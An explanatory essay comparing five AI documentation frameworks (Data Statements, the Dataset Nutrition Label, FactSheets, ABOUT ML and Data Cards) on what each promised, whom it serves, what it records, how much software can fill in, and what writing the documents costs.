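# Five AI documentation frameworks compared: Data Statements, the Dataset Nutrition Label, FactSheets, Data Cards and ABOUT ML

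## What are the five frameworks, and what did each promise?

An AI documentation framework proposes what a document about a dataset, a model or an AI service should contain, and how people should produce it. The five frameworks compared here, proposed by five groups between 2018 and 2022, are Data Statements, the Dataset Nutrition Label, IBM's FactSheets, the Partnership on AI's ABOUT ML and Google's Data Cards. All five responded to roughly the same problem, which is that people who start using an AI system after it is built often don't know where its data came from or how it was tested, even though its builders tend to know both.

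*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) aims to address the problems that arise when developers build technology on data from one population and then use it on another. It gives a hypothetical example in which a university hospital in the US Upper Midwest works with the university's computer scientists to build DiseaseAlert. The program scans Twitter for signs of infectious disease and alerts doctors to local outbreaks. It works, and the university gives the code away. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, then uses it on local tweets, but the program detects health trends there poorly and leads doctors to order needless tests. After a long search, the developers trace the problem to a third-party filter that decides whether a tweet is in English. Its makers had trained it only on highly edited US and UK text, so it classed most of the relevant Abuja tweets as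 "not English", and DiseaseAlert discarded them at the first step.

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as tweets, photographs or rows in a table, that developers use to build or test a system. Annotations are labels that people (or software, with people correcting it) add to those examples, such as the part of speech of each word or the mood of a restaurant review. A model is what developers get when they run a training procedure over a dataset, and the language filter is one example.

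Bender and Friedman call a system biased only if it systematically disadvantages some people and the outcome is unfair. The Abuja failure is a case of emergent bias, which appears when people use a system with a population or in a setting it wasn't built for. Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters a system through its data. Their example is a program that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings, because the web text behind it often put the word "Mexican" near unpleasant words.

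Bender and Friedman argue that, with a description of the training data for every component, the hospital's IT staff in Abuja could have seen that the filter had learned from text quite unlike their local tweets. The staff could then have asked for another filter, or for someone to retrain this one, before any patient was involved. Bender and Friedman explain that they invented the story because the effects of a documentation practice emerge only once people use it. The story assumes that the filter's makers write the description, the university passes it on, and somebody in Abuja reads it and draws the right conclusion.

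### The proposals in order

Two other proposals from 2018 come up often in this literature. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) observed that every electronic component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results, and proposed the same for every dataset. A datasheet answers a set of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected it and what others should use it for. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed documentation for trained models. A model card is a one- or two-page report that describes a model's intended use and gives its measured performance by characteristics such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of them.

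**Data Statements** are the oldest of the five frameworks, counting from the talks that Bender, a linguist, and Friedman, from an information school, began giving in November 2017. The journal paper followed in December 2018. A Data Statement describes a language dataset, especially whose language it contains and who labelled it. Bender and Friedman thought researchers were leaving this information out. Papers presenting new datasets described the labelling process with care but rarely described the speakers or the labellers. In surveys of two conferences, between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language studied, which always appeared to be English.

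Bender and Friedman modelled Data Statements on practice in medicine and psychology, where authors must report standard facts about the people they study. The guidelines for reporting randomised medical trials, for example, include an item on who was eligible to take part, so that doctors can judge whether a result applies to their own patients. Bender and Friedman proposed a comparable schema, a fixed list of headings that each document must address. They promised that it would reduce exclusion and bias in language technology, make claims about how far results generalise more precise, protect companies from "public embarrassment", and eventually lead to technology that meets its users "in their own preferred linguistic style". They said that Data Statements would not solve the problem of bias by themselves, but that the field could not begin to address it without something like them.

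**The Dataset Nutrition Label** (the Label, for short) came out as a draft in May 2018. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, worked mostly at MIT and Harvard, and they started from a complaint about timing. Developers usually discover a data problem after they have built the model and perhaps after it has hurt someone, at which point they go back and begin again. In an online survey, 47% of respondents reported some analysis of the data before building a model, while 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for doing so. (The authors concede that the survey reached few people, mostly Americans and Europeans in private companies.)

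The Dataset Nutrition Label proposed a short standard summary that a specialist could scan before choosing a dataset, modelled on the panel that US law has required on many foods since the 1990s. It was meant to cover any dataset, but the prototype handled only tables and was demonstrated on records of drug companies' payments to doctors. The paper said the Label would "drive more robust data analysis practices" and help specialists find the best dataset for their purpose, which would improve their models. It also said publishers would collect better data because they would know that users expected an explanation.

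Some evidence supported the analogy. Holland and colleagues cite industry figures showing that more than 80% of consumers look at the food label when deciding what to buy or eat, and that about a third had stopped buying a food because of it. But manufacturers are legally required to print those labels. A closer precedent is a "nutrition label" for website privacy policies, which was not legally required. In user tests, people found information faster and more accurately with it than with the alternatives. But finding information more easily doesn't necessarily lead people to build fairer models.

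Later authors cite **FactSheets** with two dates, 2018 and 2019. Seven authors posted the proposal in August 2018, under a title that did not yet contain the word "FactSheets". The settled version, *FactSheets* by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, appeared in IBM's research journal in 2019 with fourteen authors. *FactSheets* focuses on AI services, which customers use over the internet without seeing how they work inside. A speech-to-speech translation service, for example, may combine several models, each trained on different data.

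The FactSheets paper gives three reasons for documenting the service as well as its parts. First, customers' software interacts with the service and never directly with the models or datasets inside it. Second, the builders are mostly data scientists and the buyers mostly ordinary software developers, so they need a standard way to communicate. Third, safe components can add up to an unsafe system, and it may also be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. The third reason seems to me the strongest, since DiseaseAlert illustrates it almost perfectly.

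FactSheets are modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which is used in telecommunications and transport. In such a declaration, a supplier tests its own product and gives written assurance, with evidence, that it meets stated requirements. A FactSheet would contain a declaration of this kind about an AI service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The main promise was trust, which the authors linked to sales. They considered the lack of a way to tell customers how a service deals with fairness or security "a major impediment to broad AI adoption", and they compared FactSheets to the digital certificates that made online banking possible.

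Unlike the other four, **ABOUT ML** is a project to work out common practice from such proposals. The name stands for "Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles". The Partnership on AI (2019), a nonprofit with more than 90 member organisations, announced it on April 25, 2019. It covers the whole life of a machine learning system, from design through training and testing to use and maintenance.

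The organisers of ABOUT ML borrowed their method from internet standards bodies. They would publish a draft, collect public comments, have a committee of about 30 people approve changes by "rough consensus", and repeat. They would also hold panels with people affected by technology decisions but not usually consulted (Raji and Yang, 2019). Civil rights organisations and government had been largely absent from the earlier work, and nobody had recorded what people affected by these systems wanted documentation to include.

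The Partnership on AI promised to recommend something as a best practice only after a large body of evidence had accumulated in its favour, and then to try to make it an industry norm. The first draft of ABOUT ML, from 2019, had five chapters and an appendix of questions from research papers, according to the Partnership's *Get Involved* page. By mid-2021 all seven sections of the reworked text had reached version 1.0, and a "playbook" of templates was still to come, according to its *About This Document and Version Numbering*. There was still no consensus on which documentation practices worked best, according to its *Project Overview*.

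The **Data Cards** paper was the last of the five to be published, in June 2022, though Google had released the first cards in 2020. A Data Card is a structured summary of a dataset for readers in many roles. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson drew on user-centred design, in which designers build drafts, watch people use them and revise. Over 24 months, they worked with 12 teams at Google and produced 22 cards. They also brought together 30 people at Google who made or used datasets. These experts could not name any exemplary documentation, but quickly gave examples of bad documentation. Participants across the studies found documents meant to create transparency "ironically opaque".

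In the Data Cards paper, Pushkarna and colleagues concluded that documentation existed but people could not use it, so they asked authors to treat a document as a product with its own users. Their main aim was "transparent, purposeful and human-centered documentation of datasets" in the practical conditions of industry and research. They also promised that people would notice weaknesses in their own datasets as they wrote the cards.

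### How far do they compete?

The authors mostly describe their frameworks as complementary. Bender and Friedman discuss datasheets and the Label under the heading "Converging Proposals" and think several starting points will make the discussion more fruitful. Holland and colleagues call theirs "a different, yet complementary, approach". The IBM authors ask suppliers to say whether the datasets used in testing have datasheets and to attach any that exist. Pushkarna and colleagues present Data Cards as a complement to longer or more specialised documents, including Data Statements and FactSheets. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a datasheet, a Label, a Data Statement or a FactSheet could accompany each model card to describe the model's data. Including FactSheets was a mistake, since they describe services, and may reflect how blurred the boundaries between the frameworks were in the first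 year.

I am not fully persuaded that the frameworks complement one another. FactSheets and model cards describe different objects from the rest, and a supplier can sensibly attach one document to another. But a team releasing a language dataset could write a Data Statement, a Label, a datasheet or a Data Card about it, and few teams will write all four, so the proposals compete for the team's time. Gebru and colleagues nearly admit this in the 2020 revision of their paper. They say that teams will probably write datasheets only if the task fits their existing routines, and that this may sometimes mean recording less. Their examples are the Label and Google's early data card, which they describe as a lightweight datasheet. Raji and Yang found templates ranging from a single page to more than ten, and set out to consolidate them. That work was still going on in September 2025, when NIST's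 *Extended Outline* (2025) set out plans for a draft standard on documenting datasets and models. NIST, the US standards agency, meant to hand the draft over to the international standards process.

The groups behind the five frameworks overlapped. Andrew Zaldivar co-wrote both the model cards and Data Cards papers. Deborah Raji worked on model cards and then on ABOUT ML, whose consultation panels followed a method that Friedman had helped devise. The Label paper thanks Mahima Pushkarna, later the first author of Data Cards, for "productive and insightful discussions". According to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*, that project began when Hanna Wallach, from the datasheets paper, and Margaret Mitchell, from the model cards paper, suggested that the Partnership continue the work; two IBM researchers proposed something similar. The earliest proposals seem to have arisen in parallel.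 But after 2018, agreement between the frameworks is weak evidence that any of them is right, because the same people were talking to one another.

The frameworks differ most over what was missing, as the Abuja hospital example shows. Bender and Friedman would have supplied a description of whose English the filter had been trained on. The Dataset Nutrition Label would have called for someone to inspect the data before building the filter, although its prototype could not process running text. IBM's FactSheets would have made the university answer for DiseaseAlert as a whole, including the part it got from someone else, and state how the program was likely to perform on unfamiliar data. Under Google's Data Cards approach, the problem might well have been that the information already existed but in a form the hospital's staff could not use. For ABOUT ML, the Partnership on AI wanted to test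 such remedies in pilot projects before recommending any.

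## Who is supposed to read the documentation?

In the story of the Abuja hospital, the IT staff should have read about the language filter, and the patients would have benefited without seeing the document. In most of the frameworks, a professional likewise reads on behalf of the people a system affects. The frameworks differ on which professional this should be and on whether the affected people should also be able to read the document.

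### Five intended audiences

Bender and Friedman wrote their paper for "at least two distinct audiences", namely technologists who work on language and people who make technology policy. They expected developers and users to read Data Statements themselves to judge how far results generalise and where it is appropriate to use the software. They also wanted Data Statements to serve indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system they don't use, such as someone whose web page a search engine has made invisible. These people would often depend on government bodies or advocacy groups to read the statements for them. However, Bender and Friedman also advise the general public to use language technology only if the information in a Data Statement is available, which helps only people who can understand that information or know somebody who can.

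Holland and colleagues named data specialists as the Label's primary audience, including analysts, engineers and researchers as well as data scientists. These specialists choose a dataset and can still reject it before anyone builds a model. Holland and colleagues expected the Label to be most useful to newcomers and to specialists who think less about bias. They added that a public version was possible because readers need no expert training to understand many of the modules (the panels that make up a Label).

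Holland and colleagues' ratings of the expertise each module requires suggest that a public version of the Dataset Nutrition Label would contain rather little. Only three of the prototype's seven modules require little technical expertise, and these cover general facts about the file, where it came from and what each column means. A member of the public might look for signs of unfair treatment in the module that compares payments to doctors with census figures on race, but that module requires more expertise. Food labels have a similar weakness, since the "Daily Value" comparison confuses shoppers, according to research that the paper cites.

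FactSheets are written for a customer, usually a software developer who builds the AI service into something else. Arnold and colleagues argue that many businesses can't evaluate the services on sale, and that a poor choice costs them money. A supplier that explains its service clearly can therefore win customers from one that doesn't. Arnold and colleagues also say that users, "those potentially affected" and regulators must be able to audit the systems behind a service, but they base their case for FactSheets on what the buyer needs.

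In Data Cards, Pushkarna and colleagues divide the people around a dataset into producers, agents and users. Producers create the dataset and its documentation. Agents read the documentation and can decide how they or others will use the dataset. Some agents work with the data directly, while others, such as reviewers, may never do so. Users are people who use products that rely on models trained on the data. One person can belong to several groups.

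Pushkarna and colleagues found that producers tended to imagine their reader as a technical expert who already knew similar datasets, but only a few agents fit this description. They recommend writing Data Cards for agents who have technical expertise or access to it. They encourage a different document for users, who need "a significantly different set of explanations and controls" inside the product. Their definition of a user depends on contact with a product, so indirect stakeholders have no obvious place in the typology.

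ABOUT ML has two sets of readers because it produces both guidance on documentation and templates for it. The guidance is mainly for "individual champions", employees who might persuade their organisation to start documenting its systems. The Partnership on AI reasons that organisations need internal routines and tools before they can produce documents that satisfy outsiders.

The finished documents have a wider readership. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* lists developers, buyers, end users, compliance teams, outside auditors and marketing groups. It also includes people who don't use a system but are affected by it, such as those who receive a credit score from a model. These people are less likely to know that documentation could exist, but the Partnership wants them to have access to it, partly because they have less influence over the systems than the other groups.

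### How the groups learned about their readers

Bender and Friedman reasoned from "value scenarios", invented accounts of what might happen if many people adopted a practice, and did not test Data Statements on readers. The Abuja story is one of these scenarios. In another, national funding bodies pay for a study that compares all the field's Data Statements with surveys of spoken languages to find which communities have no data. In a third, set mostly in 2028, a professional association makes Data Statements compulsory, and its conferences start rejecting papers from under-represented regions because the statements are missing or inadequate. The third scenario is a useful warning that a document meant to help someone choose a dataset can end up being read only to check compliance. Bender and Friedman also admit that reading takes time, though they expect it to take far less than repairing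 a biased system already in use.

The small online survey behind the Label also found that 59% of respondents relied mainly on experience and on teaching themselves, using tutorials, blogs and online competitions, for example. People who work this way might well welcome a ready-made summary, but the survey covered how they analyse data, so it doesn't show whether they would read a Label or act on it. Holland and colleagues left user testing for later versions, though they suggested keeping all Labels in a central archive and tracking which modules people use most and least.

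Pushkarna and colleagues did much more of this work. They gave printed drafts to an outside focus group of nine people from fields such as law, policy, product design and academia, who wrote comments and discussed what transparency meant. Inside Google, the 30 experts mentioned earlier came from sixteen teams and spent three days working out when they would use such documents and what they would need from them. The researchers also surveyed 191 staff on the relative importance of 31 aspects of a dataset. The answers varied with the type of data and the respondent's job, which is good evidence that readers want different things even within one company.

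They also used reviewers as stand-ins for future readers, with mixed results. At first they gave each new Data Card to two people who did the kind of job an agent does but didn't know the dataset. The reviewers' comments were speculative and often too vague for the producers to act on. The researchers then asked reviewers to rate each card from "Poor" to "Outstanding" on five points, including its usefulness for deciding whether a dataset suits a task, and to give evidence and suggest improvements. One reviewer gave a comment specific enough for a producer to use, that a card described how to get access to the data but not which uses were suitable, because it left out the purpose of the model it mentioned. Several reviewers also felt more confident in their assessments, though that doesn't show the assessments were correct.

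The participants in these studies were professionals, most of them Google staff. ABOUT ML's consultation panels reached people outside the industry. The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington ran three of them in late 2019, using a method called Diverse Voices. The Partnership on AI records who took part:

- The panel of lay users had three members, a rideshare driver, a medical student and an office administrator.
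- The panel on low-income communities had seven. Five identified themselves as members of such communities, and two served them professionally, in jobs of the kind that an employment counsellor does.
- The procurement panel had five people who helped to buy technology, three for public bodies and two with experience in nonprofits.

The organisers offered members of the procurement panel $200 for one or two hours of reading, a two-hour meeting and another hour or two checking the revised text, according to the invitation reproduced in the Partnership on AI's *Diverse Voices Process and Artifacts*. They asked panellists what was wrong with the document, what they wished it included and what stories would illustrate their points. The Partnership's last edits before a release incorporate the panels' comments.

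The clearest change that the Partnership on AI credits to a panel is the addition of Quick Guides, coral-coloured boxes that explain ideas to lay readers in less academic language. Oddly, the reading plan at the front of the same document recommends the coral boxes to experienced users, and blue boxes of definitions to lay users and members of low-income communities. A second change probably came from the procurement panel. The Partnership on AI's *Literature Review* includes advice from "representatives of the procurement role" that test results should be part of the bidding process.

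These are modest changes to guidance for companies. The panels did not comment on the documentation of an actual system, so their comments can't show whether a rideshare driver could use a model card for the software that assigns the rides.

### Can one document serve everyone?

The Data Cards studies give the best reason to doubt it. Participants complained of opacity, which Pushkarna and colleagues trace to dense, technical language and to writers who assumed knowledge that many readers lacked. They argue that when colleagues differ in how well they understand a dataset, the one who understands it best makes the decisions in practice, and the rest tend to leave urgent or difficult questions to "the expert". The group may then lose the view of someone who knows less about data but more about the people the product will affect.

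Pushkarna and colleagues propose a layered document. Each topic in a Data Card begins with a simple question and moves on to more detailed ones, so a reader with little technical knowledge can stop early while a specialist continues. Unlike separate documents, a layered one lets people who must decide together look at the same page. It also makes datasets easier to compare. But layering is a solution for agents, who can usually ask a more technical colleague when they get stuck. An ordinary user often has nobody to ask, and Pushkarna and colleagues don't claim that a Data Card will work for that person.

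IBM moved towards separate documents. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) concluded from writing FactSheets for nearly two dozen models that "one size does not fit all". All five were among the fourteen people who wrote the original 2019 proposal, which argued that the gap in expertise between supplier and buyer made it more important to communicate in a "standardized way", as food labels do. The 2020 paper repeats this argument almost word for word but replaces "standardized way" with "consumable way", reflecting their change of view.

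Richards and colleagues describe a seven-step method for creating FactSheets. A team first interviews the intended readers about their work, their expertise and the decisions they have to make. It then interviews the people who will supply the facts, drafts a template and tries filling it in. Next, the real suppliers complete a FactSheet, and the real readers go through it item by item to identify what is missing, unnecessary or confusing. Finally, the team makes templates for other audiences. Richards and colleagues recommend starting with a 30-minute conversation with one person in each role. They had noticed that FactSheet writers find it hard to imagine what readers need, and that readers may not know either until asked in a structured way.

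Richards and colleagues' main example is a ten-question FactSheet template for developers browsing IBM's catalogue of free models. A developer who finds a model that detects objects in photographs needs to know what it is for, what inputs it takes and when it performs poorly. Richards and colleagues then imagine the developer using the model in a city service that sends repair crews to damaged property photographed by residents. A city ethics board reviewing the service would need a different FactSheet, with less about the model's design and more about privacy, since the city could probably trace a photograph to the phone's owner. The board might also ask whether the model misses damage on crowded streets, which would lead to more repairs in wealthier, less crowded districts.

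The example is persuasive, but tailoring makes FactSheets harder to compare. The original FactSheet was supposed to help buyers who couldn't evaluate competing services, and those buyers need documents that cover the same things. Richards and colleagues accept that their method won't lead organisations to a common template. They say a FactSheet may run to a hundred pages or more in some regulated industries, while a startup's may contain little more than a statement of purpose, inputs and outputs. They report that the method "will pay dividends" even with a few participants, but they don't compare the results with FactSheets written in the ordinary way. A later case study, *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022), says the earlier work had "posited" that the resulting FactSheets were useful.

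The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Draft Chapter 5* (2021) also recommends two documents, a detailed one for other teams in the same organisation and one with "fewer sensitive details" for everyone else, and advises organisations to produce them together. A shorter public document is probably easier to read. But a company may consider a high error rate for one group of people sensitive, even though that is what members of the group would most want to know.

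The frameworks therefore agree more about affected people than they first appear to. Google's and IBM's researchers both concluded that the document a professional needs is the wrong one for the public, and the Partnership on AI also planned separate versions. Getting anyone to write the public version is harder. IBM's method leaves templates for regulators and the final consumers of a service until the seventh step. By 2021 the Partnership on AI had also put internal documentation first, with the external version to be adapted from it later. A company that stops partway through either plan will have documents for its own staff and perhaps its customers, but none for the people who had no say in the system.

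## What does each document record, and who fills it in?

Someone has to supply the facts in a document before anyone can adapt it for the public. The five groups differ on which facts they want recorded and how much of that work they would give to software.

| Framework | Subject | Contents | Who supplies the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Statements (2018) | A language dataset | Nine headings, plus a short form of 60 to 100 words | The dataset's makers |
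| The Label (2018 prototype) | A table of data | Seven modules, one of them required | Whoever makes the Label, with software for the statistics |
| FactSheets (2019) | An AI service | About 40 main questions in five groups | The supplier, with software eventually doing most of it |
| ABOUT ML | A whole system, with its data and models | Questions for four phases of the system's life | The team, as each phase happens |
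| Data Cards (2022) | A dataset of any kind | 31 themes | The dataset's makers, each answering what they know best |

### The contents

The long form of a Data Statement begins with a "curation rationale", in which the dataset's makers explain which texts they chose and why. Two other headings cover the speakers (anyone who spoke or wrote the text) and the annotators who labelled it. Bender and Friedman ask for the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of both groups. The remaining headings are language variety, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, genre and topic, recording quality, anything else relevant, and the statements for any older datasets included in the new one. Bender and Friedman want the language variety given as a standard code such as en-US, along with a description as narrow as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". Researchers who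 later use the dataset print the short form in their own papers, with a pointer to the long one.

The Label's only required module is metadata, such as the file's name, size, licence and percentage of missing cells. A publisher could issue a valid Label without any information about bias. People write the metadata and the modules on the data's origins and the meaning of each column. Software can produce the basic statistics and the "pair plots", which compare any two columns. The last two modules need both software and some human judgement. One uses a statistical model to generate synthetic records, which helps when real ones are sparse, and the other compares the dataset with outside figures that Holland and colleagues call "ground truth".

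In the prototype, this comparison module adds up the drug companies' payments in each zip code and sets the totals against the zip code's racial make-up in the 2010 US census. It uses the Pearson correlation, for which the standard formula is:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the total paid in zip code i, yᵢ is, for example, the white percentage of its residents, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all zip codes. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if zip codes with an above-average white population also tend to receive above-average payments. It is near zero if there is no straight-line relationship. Holland and colleagues found that payments had a slight positive correlation with white zip codes and a slight negative one with rural zip codes. Spending per person showed similar trends.

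This correlation matters to a data specialist because a model trained on the payments could learn to use zip code as a stand-in for race. But it is only a warning sign, because the census counts residents, whereas the payments go to doctors and teaching hospitals. It can't show whether companies pay white doctors more. A large teaching hospital in a mostly white district could produce the same pattern whatever the race of its staff. Drawing conclusions about individuals from area averages is known as the ecological fallacy. A correlation near zero wouldn't rule out a link between payments and race either, since opposite patterns in two regions can cancel out. Holland and colleagues present the module as initial evidence that calls for more analysis, and they warn that faulty "ground truth" could make the comparison useless or even harmful.

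Arnold and colleagues group their FactSheet questions under purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage. The performance questions cover test data, methods and results, and whether an outsider could check them. Safety includes fairness, whether anyone can explain the service's outputs, and "concept drift", in which performance changes as real-world data comes to differ from the training data. Security covers deliberate attacks and misuse. Lineage covers the data and model history an auditor would need after something went wrong.

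The 31 themes of a Data Card range from funding and access rules to labelling, known biases and definitions of technical terms. Pushkarna and colleagues advise writing at least three questions for each new theme. The broadest, called telescopes, cover general facts, such as whether a dataset contains sensitive human attributes like race or religion. Periscopes cover details of the particular dataset, such as whether its makers collected each attribute on purpose or it can only be inferred. Microscopes cover the reasoning, such as why the makers included an attribute and how that might affect use. Teams found telescopes the easiest to answer, though the answers were of fairly little use. Microscopes were the hardest because people had to put into words what they knew but had never written down.

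Pushkarna and colleagues also offer a grid called OFTEn for finding questions that a template has missed. Its rows are stages in a dataset's life:

- Origins are the planning and sourcing.
- Factuals are counts and other things a computer can work out.
- Transformations include cleaning and labelling.
- Experience is what happened when people used the data.
- The "n=1" row is for individual examples.

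The columns are who, what, when, where, why and how. A team takes a topic such as consent and works through the cells. Under origins, it might ask how contributors agreed. It might also ask under transformations whether they agreed to the labels, and under experience whether anyone has since withdrawn, neither of which a single box marked "consent obtained" would record.

The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Process Guide* arranges its questions by phase. It takes most of them, with credit, from the other frameworks and from datasheets and model cards. Its additions include whether the team would be comfortable if somebody collected the same data from them, and when the dataset should expire. *Section 3*, the chapter of the Partnership's reference document with the detailed suggestions, gives reasons for some of the questions. A team that records why it made a dataset can later check whether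 the project has drifted, and it should hold a new review if the purpose changes. However, a company may hesitate to record its reasons because they could reveal its strategy.

The Partnership on AI made some errors when it merged the questions. Bender and Friedman ask about the demographics of "annotators and annotation guideline developers", meaning the people who label the data and the people who write their instructions. The Partnership on AI changed this to "annotators and annotation guidelines given to developers", which makes little sense, and credited the question to the datasheets paper. It also changed a question about the characteristics of "texts" to one about "tests". These errors are small, but a team that answered the questions as printed would never report who wrote the labelling instructions.

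### One dataset, five sets of questions

Bender and Friedman's first full example of a data statement describes about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. Waseem and Hovy had gathered the tweets to study automatic detection, and Bender and Friedman later wrote the statement from conversations with Waseem. Waseem and Hovy searched for contentious terms, starting with suggestions from feminist Facebook groups, and collected the timelines of some people who used them often. The tweets date from April 2013 to December 2015 and come from more than 1,500 accounts. Nobody asked the account holders about themselves, so the statement gives only cautious estimates, for example that most of them probably identify as white. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, and the racist tweets were mostly about Islam.

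The labels came from 1,065 crowdworkers and 16 experts recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism. Little is known about the crowdworkers beyond their country of residence. Of the experts, thirteen were women, eleven gave their ethnicity as white European, and only one was a native speaker of English (and Danish). A developer could reasonably infer from this that a filter trained on the tweets might do badly on racism unrelated to Islam, or might treat talk about a cooking show as a sign of sexism.

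The short form loses much of this value. In it, Bender and Friedman mention Australia and North America, the high proportion of hate speech and the two kinds of annotator, but leave out the television show and Islam. Someone who saw only the short form in another researcher's paper would miss the clearest warnings. Neither version gives the number of tweets under each label or how often the annotators agreed.

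The other frameworks would fill some of these gaps. The illustration below applies their questions to the tweets and to an imaginary moderation service that hides hateful posts.

A Label would supply the counts. Its pair plots could compare labels across accounts and show whether a few prolific users wrote most of the hateful tweets. If so, a filter trained on the data might learn how those users write and miss hateful tweets by other people. The census module would not help without locations. The 2018 prototype would also have had trouble with the tweets, because Holland and colleagues limited it to tables of fewer than 10,000 rows.

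The people filling in a Data Card would first note that the tweets concern religion and gender, then say whether anyone intended to record the account holders' own religion or gender, and finally explain how the choice of search terms limits how the data can be used. Under other themes, they would explain how they settled disagreements between annotators and whether they delete a tweet from the dataset after its author deletes the original.

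A FactSheet would describe the moderation service. The supplier would report error rates for different groups of users, whether a person checks a post before it is removed, and how its author can appeal. The supplier would also report how easily misspelt slurs get through and how well the filter works on language from after 2015. To answer the ABOUT ML questions, the researchers would also say whether they would be happy for someone to use their own tweets this way, and when the collection becomes too old to use.

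Waseem could answer most of the questions about the dataset, but the supplier of the service might have downloaded the labels without speaking to him. Arnold and colleagues recognise this difficulty and expect the supplier of a combined service to get information from the organisations behind its components, much as retailers pass their customers' demands on to manufacturers. That could work between companies with a contract, but a university researcher who gave a dataset away years ago has less reason to reply.

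### Specific or general headings?

Bender and Friedman defended narrow headings, arguing that datasheets needed broad categories to suit every kind of data, while language data called for more specific ones. The tweets support this view, since a general question about human attributes might not have led anyone to report that the expert annotators were mostly native speakers of Danish. Pushkarna and colleagues started with a single template for all datasets but moved most questions specific to one type of data, such as images or audio, into optional blocks.

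Data Statements have since moved some way towards the general approach. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes an online workshop in May 2020 where 38 language-technology practitioners from 16 countries tried out the original schema, most of them on their own datasets. The 29 datasets ranged from Twitter posts to proverbs, and just over half were in varieties of English. The researchers revised the schema in response, compared it closely with datasheets to find what was still missing, and released Version 2 in 2021.

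Version 3 of the data statement schema, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, has 17 headings. It keeps the 2018 schema's questions on language varieties, speakers and annotators, which seem to have been necessary but not sufficient, since it also adds headings that include data processing, limitations, ethical review, distribution and maintenance. Most of the added headings would suit a dataset of photographs equally well.

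In this version, the document also serves as a plan. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting the headings before collecting any data, partly because teams forget the reasons for their decisions. The change grew out of McMillan-Major's doctoral work on learning from Deaf and Indigenous communities. The term "speakers" is now "language users", to include people who sign, and authors should publish the statement in the dataset's language as well as in more widely used ones.

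If a dataset consists entirely of text written by software, McMillan-Major and Bender also want its makers to describe, where possible, the people whose language the software was trained on. They ask for similar information about automatic annotations. There may be no good way to do this for software trained on a large part of the web.

The debate over how much to prescribe continues. In September 2025 NIST asked reviewers whether its draft templates struck the right balance between detail and flexibility, which parts it should require, and whether it could combine the templates for datasets and models.

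### How much can software fill in?

The Label and FactSheets teams were the most hopeful about automation. Holland and colleagues planned an application that would fill in as many fields as possible and alert the author to the rest. It would store each Label in JSON, which both people and programs can read, so that someone could search the planned archive for, say, face datasets with a certain licence and more than 100,000 samples. But they said that statistics only flag a pattern and that a specialist still has to find out why it is there. A later edition of the Label added intended uses, according to McMillan-Major and colleagues, and only a person can specify those.

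Arnold and colleagues went further and envisaged automating nearly the whole FactSheet. This is hard to believe because their questions include what trade-offs the supplier made between individuals' rights and its business interests, and whether the development team has a diversity of opinions. Software can't work these out, though it can log which data trained a model, when someone last updated it and how it scored on a test.

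Pushkarna and colleagues give a more convincing account of which fields to automate. They found that software is often more accurate than people at answering periscope questions, which tend to involve counts and summaries, but that readers strongly opposed automating any field that contained assumptions or reasons. Pushkarna and colleagues would automate a field only if the result is sure to be accurate, because an automatic summary can make a poor dataset look respectable.

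The Partnership on AI suggests semi-automatic updates for the parts that change often, like the tools that build software manuals from programmers' comments. It also argues that writing the document is useful in itself, because the questions make a team think about ethical problems at each step. If that is right, a team that automates the difficult answers, or has a language model write the document, will lose some of the benefit even when the answers are correct. A language model could summarise the emails in which a team discussed its choices, but if nobody recorded the reason for a choice, the model could only produce a plausible guess.

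### What the writing costs, and what it changes

Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a Data Statement takes no more than two to three hours once the information has been collected. They base this on two examples, the tweets and a set of interviews from the Rwanda war crimes tribunal. They knew the schema unusually well, and Friedman also knew the interviews from having worked on them. Collecting the information takes extra time, which grows with the number of speakers and annotators. Asking people about their demographics may also require approval from an ethics board.

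One of Google's Data Cards took about 20 hours, not counting the redesign of the dataset that it prompted. The figure isn't directly comparable with the estimate for Data Statements, because a Data Card covers more ground and the 20 hours may include gathering the information. The card described a test set for translation, built from Wikipedia biographies. The team had noticed that some models relied on names to guess a person's gender and that earlier datasets had too few names from outside America, so it wanted a more varied set. Writing the card made the team review how it had chosen the data and what it had assumed. Colleagues who read the card pointed out that gender was hard to establish from the biographies, and the team agreed to rely on gendered words in the text. Pushkarna and colleagues report that this rethinking lengthened the project but led to "a more principled and intentional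 dataset".

The other Google case involved 100,000 boxes drawn around people in 30,000 photographs, with labels for each person's apparent age and gender. The makers noted in the Data Card that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and internal reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable. Such levels were fairly normal for this kind of data, and the team attributed them to the size of the boxes, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the image. The makers then added a section on box sizes, with charts.

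Software could have produced the 40% in this case, but the figure was of little use until somebody explained it. The two cases are limited evidence that documentation improves datasets, because Pushkarna and colleagues helped to make both cards and had no similar team without a card for comparison. In the photograph case, they describe an improvement to the card, but the labels did not change. Both teams also wrote their cards late, which made the task feel like much more work, and the translation team said that some of the feedback would have been more useful at the design stage.

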